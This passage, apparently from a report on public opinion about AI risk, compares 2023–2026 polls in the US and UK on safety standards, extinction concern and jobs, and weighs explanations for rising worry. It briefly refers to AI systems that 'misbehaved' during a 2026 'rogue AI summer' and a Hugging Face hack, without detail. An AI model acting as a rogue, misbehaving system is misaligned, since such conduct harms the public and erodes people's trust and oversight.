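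Support is lower when people are asked about falling behind other countries. In Politico's poll, according to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. In the same poll, 48% favored a pause in developing more advanced systems, and 31% wanted development to continue. The 86% who supported safety standards had also accepted slower progress, but their question didn't mention other countries getting ahead. Campaigners who quote the 86% can expect their opponents to bring up China, as Trump and Cruz already do.

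Many people have no opinion on specific AI laws. In the spring, 75% told YouGov they wanted more regulation of AI. But when asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, one of the main disputes in Washington, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favor and 30% were not sure.

### Britain and the countries without a series

In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Earlier that month, 23% of Americans told YouGov that advances in AI made them feel scared. The gap does not show that Britons are more frightened, because King's College London asked people to agree or disagree with the statement "I am afraid of AI", a format that tends to raise agreement, while YouGov asked Americans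 to pick their feelings from a long list.

British concern also seems to be rising, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in the week of the September warnings. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether human extinction from AI was "realistic or unrealistic". This differs from asking about likelihood or concern, because someone can call a 2% chance realistic, so the answers should not be compared directly with the American ones.

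All three long series come from the United States. None of the polls described here covered China or India, and there is little more evidence of what people in the European Union think about extinction risk, since Battiston and colleagues asked Germans and Italians about automation and jobs. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a treaty. American voters might persuade their own government to negotiate, but polling them doesn't show what people in China know about the danger, or whether the Chinese government would care what its citizens thought.

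### Why opinion changed

Campaigners would like to take credit for the rise in awareness, and the dates partly fit. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book between the Observatory's surveys of April 2024 and December 2025, and the film of *AI 2027* appeared in the same period. But the numbers look too small for the campaigns to have done it directly. A ten-point rise among roughly 270 million American adults is 27 million people. By the earlier rough guess that one view in forty makes a lasting difference, that many people would require

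27,000,000 × 40 ≈ 1.1 billion views

in eight months, or more than a hundred videos as successful as the *AI 2027* film. Even if one view in ten were enough, it would still take 270 million. The Observatory's sample may exaggerate the national rise, and the campaigns probably also had indirect effects, for instance by giving journalists people to interview when an AI misbehaved. They might explain a point or two of the rise, and more only if those indirect effects were large.

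AI's own progress better explains the changes in opinion in 2023. Unprompted awareness and Pew's measure of general concern both rose soon after ChatGPT appeared, before most of the large campaigns existed. But AI kept improving through 2024, when concern about extinction was falling. Perhaps people respond mainly to progress they can see for themselves, as they could when they first talked to a chatbot, and less to improvements on a mathematics benchmark, which are much easier to miss.

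The Observatory's author attributes the latest rise to faster progress and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. The Hugging Face hack became public in July, just before the August survey, and Engagious had seen how strongly the story affected people who heard it. This is the best-supported explanation for a rise in those months. But the previous survey was in December, so some of the ten-point rise may have happened before July. Concern about extinction had also recovered by the spring, so the summer's incidents can't explain that change.

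Fear for jobs is common. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, and CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority still expected it to take away jobs, as they had over the past year. But the share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI barely changed in YouGov's polls, at 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026, while concern about extinction fell by about ten points and then recovered. The jobs issue may still have contributed indirectly to concern about extinction, because people who hear about AI every week, for whatever reason, may think of it more readily when a pollster asks what could end humanity.

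Party politics is the most plausible reason for the growing gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, about half of each party was. Trump made faster AI development a priority, and several AI investors became his allies, which gave Democrats new reasons to distrust the industry. Engagious also found that warnings from AI executives convinced liberals more than conservatives. But politics probably affected who became worried more than how many people did. If three in ten Americans are liberals, a 19-point rise among them adds less than six points to the national figure.

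These causes also reinforce one another, because progress in AI makes incidents more serious and incidents give campaigners and politicians something to talk about. A pollster could learn more by asking everyone who names AI as a possible cause of extinction where they first heard the idea and whether they had thought about it before that year.
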